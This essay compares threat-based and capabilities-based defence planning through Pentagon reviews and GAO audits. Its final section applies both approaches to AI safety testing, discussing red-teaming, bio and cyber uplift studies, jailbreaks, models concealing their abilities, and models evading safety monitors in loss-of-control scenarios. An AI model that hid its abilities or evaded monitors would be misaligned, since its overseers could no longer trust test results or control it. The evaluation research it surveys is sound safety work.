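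The invasion example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a large army takes weeks to assemble, which gives the United States time to put 200 shooters in place and prepare to suppress the air defences within a day. A small army attacks by surprise, when only 100 shooters are present and suppressing the air defences takes five days. If the other variables take their easier values, the formula gives an advance of 101 km for the large army and 219 km for the small one. A planner who tested only the large army, assuming it was the worst case, would miss the deeper advance.

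Davis also claims that a force able to handle the spanning set will be able to handle the cases in between. This is reasonable for the invasion, because the halt distance grows steadily as any of the variables gets worse. A force that can stop 3,000 vehicles in time can stop 2,000 in the same circumstances. The claim is much weaker if performance can collapse suddenly between two tested cases, or if it depends on something the analysts never varied. The strike example left out the size of the attack and whether the target would be moving when the weapon arrived. According to the paper it comes from, a real study would have to include both.

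They also say that building a spanning set is "not straightforward" and that its quality depends on the thinking behind it. By 2016 Davis called this straightforward for analysts, though not for committees. The earlier description seems fairer, because analysts can compute where a model's results change but have to decide for themselves what goes into the model.

### Whether the contrast with threat-based planning is false

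Like Davis, CSIS's 2017 essay *Bad Idea* finds the usual contrast between threat-based and capabilities-based planning misleading. It calls the debate "largely false" and says that both methods assess threats but differ in the range they examine. It argues that nobody today wants to plan for only two threats. Tagarev and Ivanova also sort planning methods by how they handle uncertainty. In threat-based planning a single scenario dominates, while at the next level planners look for capabilities that can meet a set of challenges.

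A threat-based planner cannot switch to capabilities-based planning just by writing more scenarios, because thirty scenarios with fixed assumptions cover only thirty points in a very large space of circumstances. The planner would also have to vary the warning time, the allies and the other assumptions within each scenario.

The two kinds of planner also choose cases for different reasons. A threat-based planner picks a war because it seems likely or especially dangerous, while a planner building a spanning set picks one because it strains the forces in a way that the other cases do not. The second planner could leave out the most likely war if another case made the same kinds of demands and was harder. Some difference between the approaches therefore remains, because the two planners might buy different things with the same budget and intelligence reports.

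Colonel Michael Pietrucha, writing in USNI News in 2015, thinks the difference is large and that capabilities-based planning has been a disaster. He complains that it replaces real countries with a generic enemy that has weapons but no location, allies or aims. His example, like Johnson's missile, is a weapon whose value depends on where it is used. A short-range stealth fighter could be very useful in Europe, which has plenty of airfields, but distances in the Pacific are so great that range and payload matter much more than stealth.

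This is a good argument against planning for a generic enemy, but Davis does not recommend that. He wants planners to vary their assumptions about bases, allies and terrain, among other things, and a planner who did so would discover the fighter's problem. Pietrucha's own remedy is to study China, Russia, North Korea and Iran separately, which is already very different from planning for one dominant scenario, since each country has its own geography and way of fighting.

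The historical record also does not clearly favor one method over the other. Davis was the lead author of a 1979 Pentagon study of possible wars in the Persian Gulf, which he counts as an early case of capabilities-based planning. It led to ships loaded with equipment for Marine brigades that could fight anywhere in the world, and to the headquarters that became US Central Command. He says the capabilities used in the 1991 Gulf War go back to those decisions. But the study's illustrative scenario was an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, which happened in 1990, so a supporter of threat-based planning could claim the success just as easily.

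CSIS would rather have planners debate how to divide money between known gaps and needs that a wider set of scenarios might reveal. That is a better question, but planners can't answer it with either method. Ralph Peters, a retired Army officer, argued for putting known gaps first during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he asked whether someone whose hilltop house was on fire should put out the flames or buy flood insurance. The comparison is a little unfair because the Pentagon has to address both current and future needs, and it has to start preparing for future ones years in advance.

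### Whether uncertainty can justify any purchase

If planners must prepare for a wide range of circumstances, someone can always describe a circumstance that calls for a favourite weapon. In *Defense Planning for Threats, Not Capabilities*, Treverton, Patterson and Wachendorf (2017) object that uncertainty "will admit almost anything, dispose of almost nothing." They think this lets the armed services pursue their traditional projects and neglect what commanders need soon. They doubt the United States would have built its littoral combat ships, which were nimble but dangerously vulnerable, if planners had concentrated on imminent threats.

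They support the objection by quoting Davis, who wrote that nobody would seriously spend nearly $400 billion a year on insurance against the abstract possibility of a threat somewhere, sometime. Davis was defending capabilities-based planning when he wrote this, and was explaining that its users also plan for threats.

His main reply is that the definition includes a budget for this reason. This is only a partial answer, because a budget limits total spending but does not show which purchase to cut. To rule something out, planners need a test that it can fail, such as stopping the army within 100 km. Davis went further in 2016 and proposed that the spanning set should be both necessary and sufficient for the services' programmes. A service would have to pass every case, and it could not demand money for cases outside the set. This would constrain the services, but it would move the argument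 to the choice of cases, because a service that wanted a particular aircraft would have reason to lobby for a case that needed it.

Treverton and his co-authors also share General Mattis's worry about public support, and Davis's method does not remove that worry. But they accept that defence planning has never been based entirely on threats or entirely on capabilities, so they are asking for a change of emphasis more than of method.

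### Whose capabilities

The Pentagon's 2001 review used "capabilities" in two senses within a few sentences. It said that planners could anticipate the capabilities an adversary might use, and recommended focusing more on how an enemy might fight than on who the enemy would be. It then said that planners must identify the capabilities American forces would need. A reader could reasonably conclude that the new method was based on the enemy's capabilities, America's, or both.

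Even when officials meant their own side, they used "capability" for an objective, the tasks needed to reach it, and the soldiers and equipment that carried out those tasks. Taking a hill, moving under fire and an infantry company could all be capabilities. An official definition from the middle of the decade described a capability as the ability to achieve a desired effect, but it also included standards, conditions, means, ways and tasks, so it did little to make the word easier to use.

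Davis answers that the most important capabilities are abilities to carry out missions. The enemy's abilities are then part of the circumstances. In the invasion example, the enemy's speed and size are circumstances, while the number of shooters and their effectiveness depend on what the United States buys. The delay depends on both sides. The two senses of "capability" do little harm once planners have named a mission and written down the variables. They cause problems when planners list the enemy's weapons and try to match each with a better one, a habit Pietrucha complains about.

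In *Implementing Capability Based Planning within the Public Safety and Security Sector*, Hales and Chouinard (2011) reviewed how Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States had used the method. They found that planners need a shared list of capabilities to combine their results, but that a single way of dividing up capabilities had proved impractical. Planners can define a capability by an activity or by an outcome. For emergency services, Hales and Chouinard prefer activities because that makes it clearer who is responsible for what. Davis prefers missions because they keep attention on results, so the best unit may depend on whether the planner is assigning work or judging success.

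### Equipment that serves several missions

A long-range bomber can strike a terrorist camp, destroy a bunker, help halt an invasion and deter a war without being used. If the Pentagon asks whether the bomber is good value for one of these missions, it has to decide how much of the bomber's cost to assign to that mission. In its strike example, RAND found that this decision largely determined the answer. The bomber looked attractive if a small share of its cost was assigned to the strike mission, but not if most of it was.

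The monograph recommends judging an expensive purchase against every mission it would serve before dividing its cost among them. For example, if a bomber is worth buying overall, officials could charge the strike mission only for the extra aircraft it needs. The monograph acknowledges that this division may still be somewhat arbitrary.

The problem arises mainly when separate offices each rank purchases for their own missions. Davis's 2002 scorecard avoids it by adding up a purchase's value in every category and comparing the total with its full cost. Someone still has to choose the weights, but not what fraction of a bomber's cost belongs to counter-terrorism. Threat-based planners have the same problem but are less likely to notice it, because they charge the bomber's whole cost to the main war and treat its other uses as free.

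### How many cases are enough

The number of cases to analyze can grow very quickly as variables are added. Davis describes a study that used about a dozen variables to analyze one mission, halting an invasion, in one region. With only three values for each, twelve variables make 531,441 combinations.

Davis proposes using simple models with few variables. He says a good analyst with a personal computer can learn within hours which combinations lead to success and which to failure. Large, detailed models take too long to set up for this, and important assumptions tend to be buried in their data. Davis found in 2016 that Pentagon analysts had seldom varied their detailed baseline cases, because every variation required a new plan of operations and new data.

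Simple models may leave out the factors that decide a real battle, so Davis wants analysts to check selected cases with detailed models, war games and evidence from the field. Checking only some cases makes the work manageable, but analysts still have to judge which ones to check, and they cannot learn from a simple model about a factor it omits.

Planners also have no agreed stopping point. Hales and Chouinard found general agreement that planners should use a set of scenarios, but less agreement on how many to use or how detailed to make them. The 2008 monograph tells analysts to keep revising their options and analysis until the results stabilize or time runs out.

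## What official reviews of American defence planning found

The Pentagon made capabilities-based planning its official method in 2001. GAO reports from 2002, 2007 and 2019 describe how the method fared in a large organisation whose parts compete for one budget. Judging by these reports, officials quickly adopted the method's language but did much less of the analysis it requires.

### The 2001 review

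In 1999 Congress ordered the Pentagon to review its strategy, forces and budget every four years. In the first Quadrennial Defense Review under this law, published on 30 September 2001, the Pentagon announced that it would stop building its forces around two particular wars and prepare for a range of operations against unknown enemies.

GAO's *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2002) examines how well the Pentagon did this work and whether Congress should change the law. The auditors reconstructed the timetable, compared the study teams' instructions with the legal requirements, and assessed the main analyses, including the analysis of what forces the country needed.

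The auditors praised Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his senior staff for taking part throughout, and the officials and outside analysts whom the auditors met generally welcomed the broader strategy. But the study teams had very little time. Rumsfeld first commissioned separate studies from outside experts, and he did not approve the teams' instructions until 22 June. Their final results were due on 11 July. The team studying military bases needed to know what forces would use them, but the force team was still working this out, so the bases team relied on older work that assumed the previous strategy.

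Officials concluded that the existing forces could generally carry out the new strategy at moderate risk. According to GAO, they relied mainly on existing war plans and military judgement and made little use of computer models. They concentrated on the near future and on the main combat forces, leaving out the support units that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, had identified as the greatest risk. They told Congress little about how much warning they had assumed or how long they expected the wars to last.

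The Pentagon announced a new method while still judging its forces largely by the old one. This is weak evidence about whether the new method works, because nobody had really tried it. Officials mostly blamed a lack of time, which is believable given the dates. Some added that future force needs are inherently hard to study when threats are uncertain. That explanation is more worrying, because capabilities-based planning is meant for uncertain threats.

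### The 2006 review

The next review came out in February 2006. By then, planners had had more than four years to learn capabilities-based planning, and they had been instructed to use it. To check whether they had, GAO's *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2007) listed eight elements of the method, drawn from Pentagon and outside studies. These included surveying what the present force can do and comparing ways of filling the gaps.

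The main analysis was Operational Availability 06, a study by the Joint Staff, which works for the Chairman. Its planners assumed two overlapping conventional wars and 23 smaller operations over seven years. They counted the units these would need and compared them with the force planned for 2012. The Navy had enough units, but the air, ground and special operations forces had some shortages.

Senior officials then asked for a second version with demands like those of the war in Iraq. This time all four kinds of force fell short. They could handle an Iraq-like commitment, one conventional war and only 11 of the 23 smaller operations.

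This improved on planning for two wars alone, and the second version gave senior officials a more realistic picture of the demands on their forces. But in the terms of Davis's method, the planners widened the range of circumstances without including a choice between forces. They tested the same force each time, so they could learn that it was too small for some combinations of operations, but not whether a different mix of units would have done better.

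Other teams studied parts of the force separately. One compared options for fighter and attack aircraft. Another asked whether ground forces could meet a broad range of demands without relying heavily on reservists, but its remit excluded adding ground forces, and it did not fully consider Iraq. Nobody combined these studies. According to GAO, the problem arose because no person or office had overall responsibility for capabilities-based planning and the Pentagon had never issued full written guidance on how to do it.

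The Pentagon replied that it had assessed its needs within each capability area. Such assessments can help planners choose between two fighter jets, but not decide whether to buy fewer jets and recruit more infantry.

The review also concluded that the forces had enough people. It set targets for 2012 of 482,400 active soldiers and 175,000 active marines. In January 2007, less than a year later, the Secretary of Defense announced plans for 65,000 more soldiers and 27,000 more marines.

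The Pentagon could not show how it had reached either conclusion. This suggests carelessness more strongly than the reversal does, since the demands of a war can change within a year. The team that studied personnel had taken the existing total as given and looked only at the mix of skills. When the Pentagon asked for 92,000 more troops, it did not identify the analysis behind that number.

Officials also had trouble measuring risk. In 2001 the Pentagon had introduced a framework with four kinds of risk: failing in a near-term conflict, failing to recruit and train enough people, failing to invest for future challenges, and managing the department badly. A coordinating group was supposed to give the 2006 study teams ways to measure these risks. It found the measures too hard to develop and never issued guidelines, so several teams relied mainly on professional judgement.

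One team, for example, reviewed information about future threats and decided that the Pentagon needed medical defences against genetically engineered biological agents. It discussed what would happen to American troops exposed to such an agent without those defences. GAO wanted a "data-driven" assessment, but it is hard to see what data could have established the likelihood of an attack with a weapon that might not yet exist. The team's judgement may have been sensible, but without a common measure, senior officials could not easily compare this danger with a shortage of infantry.

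### Support for Strategic Analysis

During the 1990s each armed service made its own assumptions about future wars when it argued for its budget, and these tended to favour the forces it already preferred. If the Navy wanted ships and the Air Force wanted fighters, the Secretary of Defense had no common basis for comparing the two requests. Officials say this frustrated Donald Rumsfeld when he held the post. In 2002 the Pentagon created what became Support for Strategic Analysis, a shared library of scenarios that every service was supposed to use as its starting point.

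Three offices built the library. The policy office described each threat and the main strategic assumptions. The Joint Staff set out how American forces would respond and which major units they would use. The office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) then produced a "Detailed View", which estimated the numbers and types of units needed.

GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) found that this system had not given senior leaders the analysis they needed to decide on forces. The auditors compared the scenarios and the services' studies with the Pentagon's guidance, and interviewed officials from the three offices and the four services. They gave three connected reasons for the failure.

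First, the scenarios were too detailed to keep current. The services wanted enough detail to run their models of whole campaigns, and the offices wanted everyone to agree. A single Detailed View took one to two years to build and approve, and was hard to vary once finished. CAPE stopped making new ones in 2012. Some of the missing detail then ended up in the Joint Staff's product, which became slower to produce, and the Joint Staff stopped making it in 2015. By September 2018 the library had no Detailed View for any threat. The services updated the old material themselves, so their analyses no longer had the common starting point that the system was meant to provide.

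The services also rarely used the scenarios to question their own plans. Officials told GAO that the services were reluctant to do or share studies of unconventional options, for fear of putting their forces at risk. The services had used their role in writing the scenarios to ensure that their favourite ships, aircraft and units were included. They seldom tested important assumptions. All four tended to assume that their forces would be highly ready for war, although they were still reporting readiness problems that they expected to take at least four years to fix.

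Fear for their budgets was one reason, but service officials also said they had few analysts and could change only a small part of their spending in any year, because salaries, existing forces and signed contracts took up most of it. A service that can move only a little money has less reason to study a radically different force.

Finally, no office or process compared options across the services. The Pentagon made these choices mainly in its annual budget review, which left little time for analysis and usually covered only a few topics. Meanwhile, the Navy was proposing to expand its fleet by as much as 25%, and the Air Force wanted 24% more squadrons. In a 2016 memo, two of the Pentagon's most senior leaders conceded that wars and major budget cuts, not Support for Strategic Analysis, had driven the large shifts in spending since the Cold War.

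### The Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System

The Pentagon used a separate process to approve requirements for new equipment. The Joint Staff started the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS, in 2003 to find gaps in what the services could do together and recommend ways to fill them. A service that wanted a new weapon wrote a document describing the ability it needed. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, made up of the services' vice chiefs and chaired by the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then decided whether to validate the document.

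The Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) was meant to bring capabilities-based planning into procurement. Planners would start from a missing ability and consider several ways to supply it from air, sea, land or space. But by 2007 the Government Accountability Office was reporting that JCIDS did not yet identify gaps and duplication across the Department of Defense as intended. Programmes also gained momentum before senior leaders had assessed whether they were affordable or feasible.

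The complaints grew over the next two decades. Greenwalt (2025), in *JCIDS is dead. Thank God. Here’s what comes next*, puts the time needed to approve one document at 800 days. Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official now at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks a worse fault was that approval brought no money, so a service could spend two years proving that it needed something and still have no budget for it. This objection is serious for JCIDS but hardly applies to Davis's version of the method, which includes a budget by definition.

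The council does not seem to have been very selective either. Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, said its members "never met a military service requirement they didn't like", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform*. This may be because every service had a seat on the council and wanted its own proposals approved.

Another former Air Force official, Eric Felt, pointed out that the most successful recent programmes had all been exempt from JCIDS. That is some evidence against JCIDS, but programmes may win exemptions because they are urgent or have powerful supporters, and either would also help them succeed.

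In a memo dated 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to shut JCIDS down. Breaking Defense quoted former officials and experts, most of whom approved. A serving official was less sure, because JCIDS had at least let the services see what the others were building. The official's example was the Army buying small drones that would be of little use across the great distances of the Pacific. Pietrucha warned of much the same mistake with a short-range fighter, but he blamed capabilities-based planning.

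### Ranked problems and a reserve fund

The replacement starts from military problems and ties them to money. The Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a November version of the order from a Pentagon that now calls itself the Department of War, sets out four main parts:

1. The oversight council stops approving the services' documents wherever the law allows. It draws up an annual ranked list of Key Operational Problems, based on the defence strategy and other guidance.
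2. A new engineering group takes the highest-ranked problems to industry, studies possible solutions and runs experiments on them.
3. A new board, led by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman, chooses problems from the top of the list, and the Deputy Secretary and Vice Chairman can add others. It recommends what to fund, and in exceptional cases it can single out a service's programme for change or cancellation.
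4. CAPE holds back part of the budget as a Joint Acceleration Reserve, which pays for the solutions that the board supports.

The ranked list resembles the operational challenges in Davis's method, since both begin with something that forces have to do. The board also fills part of the gap that GAO described in 2019, because it can compare uses of money across the services. But the order does not require anyone to vary the warning time, the allies or the other circumstances in which a solution has to work. It also returns most decisions about requirements to the services, which had been reluctant to question their own plans. The order leaves CAPE to propose the size of the reserve each year, and if the reserve is small, the board will control little of what the Pentagon buys.

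The new rules took effect on 15 January 2026. Pentagon briefing slides titled *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)* show some changes from the original order. The ranked list now consists of "Joint Operational Problems", and the Key Operational Problems are one of its sources. Regional and other combatant commanders can state a requirement without finding a service to sponsor it, which should help with cases like the Army's drones. The council can still call in a service's programme if it duplicates another or won't work with the other services' equipment. According to the slides, "productive adversarial debate" will replace consensus.

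They define success as routinely solving the hardest problems within one budget cycle, with funded equipment that works across the services. This test is demanding, and it is too early to apply it. The reserve begins with the fiscal year 2027 budget, which started in October 2026, so it has had almost no time to pay for anything.

### What an audit of planning can establish

GAO mostly audits procedure. It can check whether planners compared options, tested assumptions and recorded their reasons, but its reports don't measure whether the resulting forces fought better or cost less. A poor procedure can still lead to a good decision. Despite its faults, the 2006 review called for 15% more special operations forces and 3,700 more people in civil affairs and psychological operations. The Army had neglected civil affairs in its plans for two wars, and the military badly needed such troops in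 Iraq. We can't judge from the weakness of the analysis whether this was the right number, or whether other units should have come first.

There is also no comparison group. The Pentagon used threat-based planning mainly against the Soviet Union and capabilities-based planning mainly during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, so any difference in results could be due to the enemies, the budgets or the people in charge rather than the planning method.

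Some of the evidence is secret. For the 2002 report, GAO could not see the Pentagon's preparatory work from before June 2001, including the outside studies Rumsfeld had commissioned. The 2019 report is a public version of a secret one and omits the services' most doubtful assumptions. Outsiders therefore have to trust the auditors' judgement on some of the most important points.

Even full access would not reveal what an enemy would have done against a different force. If China does not attack Taiwan for ten years, the record may not show whether American forces deterred it or it never intended to attack.

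The auditors' standards can be disputed too. GAO compiled its own list of what capabilities-based planning requires, and it tends to prefer measuring risk to judging it. Davis trusts estimated probabilities less. The Pentagon also complained that parts of the 2019 report reflected the views of particular offices.

These limits matter less for the narrower question of whether the Pentagon did what its chosen method required. Reviewers can answer that fairly well from documents and interviews, and they found that it mostly had not.

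### The method or the institution

The Pentagon argued in 2019 that Support for Strategic Analysis was fundamentally sound but had been poorly implemented. One way to test this is to look for the same failures before 2001, when the Pentagon still planned for named enemies.

| Failure | Planning for two named wars | After the change of method |
|---|---|---|
| Too few alternative forces | GAO found that the 1997 review did not examine enough alternatives | The main study for the 2006 review tested only the planned force |
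| Untested assumptions | The Army dropped its tests of chemical attack, closed ports and late redeployment in 1998 | The services tended to assume high readiness |
| Scenarios too costly to revise | Mazarr and colleagues describe planners' reluctance to reopen scenarios that many offices had agreed | A single Detailed View took one to two years |

All three failures appear under both methods, so capabilities-based planning probably did not create them. GAO's *Defense Planning*, which draws on the 1993 and 1997 reviews, had already called for realistic assumptions and analysis of the whole force. The services' fear of losing forces would discourage honest comparisons under any method that might favour another service's weapon. AEI's *Durable Defense* (2026) argues more broadly that the Pentagon's incentives favour continuity over experiment despite repeated reforms.

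Some of the trouble seems to come from the method, because capabilities-based planning depends more on comparing alternatives than threat-based planning does. Without that comparison, a threat-based planner still produces a requirement that others can check, while a capabilities-based planner has a longer list of scenarios and no better reason to choose one force over another. Dividing the work by capability area can make this worse, because each team then looks for the best answer within its own area.

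The Pentagon's defence is partly right. The Pentagon built large, detailed scenarios that it could hardly vary, while Davis recommended simple models. But it had sixteen years, a large staff of analysts and two rounds of attempted repairs, in 2014 and 2016. If it still could not make the system work, that difficulty should count against the method, at least for organisations like the Pentagon. This is a weak argument for returning to threat-based planning, which the Pentagon also did badly.

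There were exceptions. For its 2019 budget, the Air Force studied how its risk would change if it bought F-35 fighters at different rates and spent different amounts on munitions and base defense. It found that it could reduce risk by holding fighter purchases steady instead of increasing them, and using the savings to build up its munitions stock. GAO gives this as an example of the tests that services ran when told to. The change was small and moved money only within the Air Force's own budget. Persuading the Air Force to give up fighters so that the Army could buy munitions would have been much harder.

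## Applying the two planning methods to AI evaluation

An AI testing team can plan its work in the same two ways as the Pentagon. It can act out a few complete attacks or failures, or it can measure abilities and behaviours that many harms would require. The team with 60 staff-weeks could build a sensible test programme either way, but it would spend the weeks very differently.

### Acting out complete scenarios

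A threat-based programme would run one large exercise for each threat model. For cyberattacks, a tester with little training could use the model to break into a copy of a company's network, steal data and demand a ransom. For biological weapons, novices could use the model while trying to produce a harmless virus in a laboratory. For loss of control, testers could give the model a goal that conflicts with its instructions, run it on a sealed network and see whether it gets past the monitoring.

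Each exercise is a point scenario because it fixes the attacker's skill, the tools, the target and the time allowed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small test of this kind, in which Reflection examined whether its Beam model would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than another model, Kimi K3, would. A rubric listed 14 things a workable plan should contain. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, the result was not statistically significant, and Reflection warns that it may not apply to other biological threats. Reflection chose this pathogen and this kind of attacker because they would convince the widest range of people. Defence planners give this as one of their reasons for naming an enemy.

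Testing a complete scenario can show whether a model can carry out the steps together. A model might write good attack code but lose track of the plan after two days, and separate tests of coding and planning could miss this. A failed exercise is harder to interpret, because if the novices make no progress, the team does not learn whether the model would have helped a trained biologist.

### The argument for copying cybersecurity

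*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teams should adopt the adversary-based threat modelling that cybersecurity teams use. A cyber red team writes down the goals, resources and usual techniques of a particular kind of attacker, then imitates that attacker. Because the range of possible attacks is enormous and red-teaming is expensive, the team concentrates on the flaws that real attackers are most likely to exploit.

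They also want red teams to test the whole system, because attackers take the easiest way in, which may be the ordinary software around the model. They relay the criticism that researchers studying jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules, often don't check whether the attacker could have found the same information with a web search.

In a comparison of 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming, none of the AI papers reported scanning a system or analysing its vulnerabilities, and none of the cyber papers reported attacking an AI component. The gap between the two fields is large, although published papers may leave out steps that the teams took.

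The argument is strongest for cyberattacks, which have the most history to draw on. It is weaker for biological weapons, and weaker still for loss of control, where the AI system itself is the adversary. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating such a system like an employee who misuses their access, but testers have no comparable history to learn from. They also advise red teams to weigh each risk by how likely it is to be exploited, which nobody knows for biological weapons or loss of control.

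Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, accepts part of this objection. Cybersecurity frameworks describe what attackers have already done, so they are less suited to adversaries who have not yet acted. Zhang still wants testers to name an attacker, and proposes describing one by six attributes, including technical skill, money and time. This would improve on a phrase like "low-skilled actor", which appears in some developers' safety policies. The developer Magic is much more specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

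A tester can also measure what a model can do without deciding who will use it. A developer usually releases one model to many people, so a result about its abilities may matter for attackers nobody has thought of. Testers can repeat the measurement on the next model and compare the results.

Evaluators have to consider the attacker again when they interpret a score. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that no cybersecurity benchmark then available linked its scores to a concrete threat, such as autonomous ransomware. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to make that link in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They wrote nine detailed attack scenarios and used the same two benchmarks for all of them. Language models playing experts, and human experts for one scenario, then estimated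 how a given score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack and succeed, and how much damage they do.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. They did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, so a team that tested with only one kind of attacker could easily have picked the wrong kind. Murray and colleagues call ability an imperfect proxy for risk and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their approach is still a reasonable compromise because running two benchmarks takes much less effort than running nine attacks, although the link from score to harm depends on judgement.

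### A table of abilities and threats

A capabilities-based programme for the running example could start from the table below, which gives a rough judgement of how much the team would learn about each threat model by testing each ability or behaviour.

| Ability or behaviour | Cyberattack assistance | Biological-weapons assistance | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long unsupervised work | A lot | Some | A lot |
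| Finding software flaws | A lot | Little | A lot |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Little | A lot | Little |
| Answering forbidden requests | A lot | A lot | Little |
| Concealing abilities or actions | Some | Some | A lot |
| Pursuing goals nobody gave it | Little | Little | A lot |

A shared test measures one ability or behaviour that is relevant to several threat models. In this table, every test that is highly informative about cyberattacks is also highly informative about another threat, so cyberattacks may not need a separate test. Biological weapons need a separate test of laboratory work, and loss of control needs one for unintended goals, because a very capable model that reliably does what its operators want is not trying to escape them.

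Concealment affects all three columns. If a model hid its skill at biology, its biological test results would look reassuring. In loss of control, hiding from the operators is part of the harm.

The first three rows are abilities, and the others are mostly behaviours. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a model's specific capabilities and its propensity to cause or contribute to harm. A team cannot infer a model's behaviour from its abilities. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks, found that models with similar scores on general-knowledge and science tests had different safety scores. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between ability and safety averaged close to zero.

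Davis would also want the team to vary the circumstances. If each of Zhang's six attributes had only three levels, there would be 729 kinds of attacker, so the team would need a spanning set. It might test a novice with a free weekend and a well-funded group of experts with a year, each with the model's safeguards on and off.

The choice of software can undo this work. CSET examined 23 red-teaming tools and found that the ones built like benchmarks are convenient but have a fixed threat model. One of them, Garak, concentrates on attackers who use unusual formatting to make a model ignore its instructions, so a team that runs only Garak is testing mainly for that kind of attacker, even if it didn't intend to.

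### What a shared week is worth

Suppose a week of shared testing does as much for each threat model as half a week of testing for that threat alone. If the team spends all 60 weeks on shared tests, it gets the effect of 30 weeks on each threat, or 90 weeks in total. The remaining loss is (1 + 1 + 0.1) × exp(−30/20) = 0.47 at the low probability of loss of control and (1 + 1 + 50) × exp(−30/20) = 11.6 at the high one.

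| How the team spends its 60 weeks | Loss left at the low probability | Loss left at the high probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks on each threat model | 0.77 | 19.1 |
| Shared tests, each week worth half a week to each threat | 0.47 | 11.6 |
| Shared tests, each week worth a third | 0.77 | 19.1 |
| Shared tests, each week worth a quarter | 0.99 | 24.6 |

If a week of shared testing is worth half a week of work on each threat, it beats the even split whichever probability of loss of control is right, so the team can prefer it without settling that argument. The advantage disappears if the shared week is worth less than a third of a week to each threat, because an even split across three threats already gives each one a third. With five threats, the threshold would be a fifth, so shared testing looks better as the number of threats grows.

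A single mistake in shared tests can hide several flaws at once, and these totals do not capture that risk. Suppose a model has all three dangerous flaws. After the equivalent of 30 weeks on each, the team has a 22% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all three is about 1%. If one mistake can hide all three, that chance could be as high as 22%. The expected loss is the same either way, but a team that worries about several disasters happening together should care about the difference.

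Some existing tests overlap so much that a team could run fewer of them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Britain's AI Security Institute, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are and how they handle harm that depends on context. About ten well-chosen questions were enough for several of the benchmarks, which cut the cost of running them by 97% to 99%. This won't free many of the 60 weeks, because expert time and laboratory trials cost far more than benchmark questions. The three factors also don't measure skill at laboratory work or at finding software flaws.

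### How well the tests predict harm

Nobody can check these tests against a real catastrophe, so researchers compare them with something more realistic than a benchmark.

Biology benchmarks seem to have overstated how much models help beginners in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested models with strong biology scores, but they did not significantly help beginners finish the laboratory tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models may still have helped, since people who had them got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and a later analysis estimated a roughly 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

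Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them. Even for computer work, a model's own score may poorly predict what a person will achieve with its help.

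*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both results, suggests that AI may help more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That fits the evidence, but both studies used models from 2025, and the review cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Other trials do not settle the question. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists human studies since 2023, several with ten participants or fewer, and their results range from no significant effect to the fourfold gain.

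The wording of a test also matters. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that can spot errors testers have planted in published laboratory protocols. This ability is not direct evidence that the model can help somebody work out why a real experiment failed. A team filling in the laboratory row of the table should probably test models on real failures.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to comparing the two planning methods directly for loss of control. It gave 13 models 29 small tasks that measured harmful motives, dangerous abilities and skill at evading monitors, and multiplied the three results into a single score. It then ran the models through 400 simulated cases based on 20 complete scenarios, counting a case as a failure only if the model achieved the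 harmful objective and a monitor missed it.

The score predicted each model's average failure rate well, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. For individual scenarios the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. The small tests were therefore much better at ranking models than at predicting which scenarios a model would fail, and a team dividing its effort among threats needs the scenario predictions more.

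Even the 0.84 may overstate the agreement between the small tasks and the scenarios. Huang and colleagues built every scenario from aspects that the small tasks also measured, so some agreement was likely. The study still gives a good reason to measure more than ability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but Gemini failed more often because it was better at evading the monitor.

Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour can also be poor guides to ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied whether results from OpenAI's test prompts predicted which kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common after a release. The prompts came from conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. Where the rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time. Replaying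 a random sample of recent conversations with the new model did so 92% of the time.

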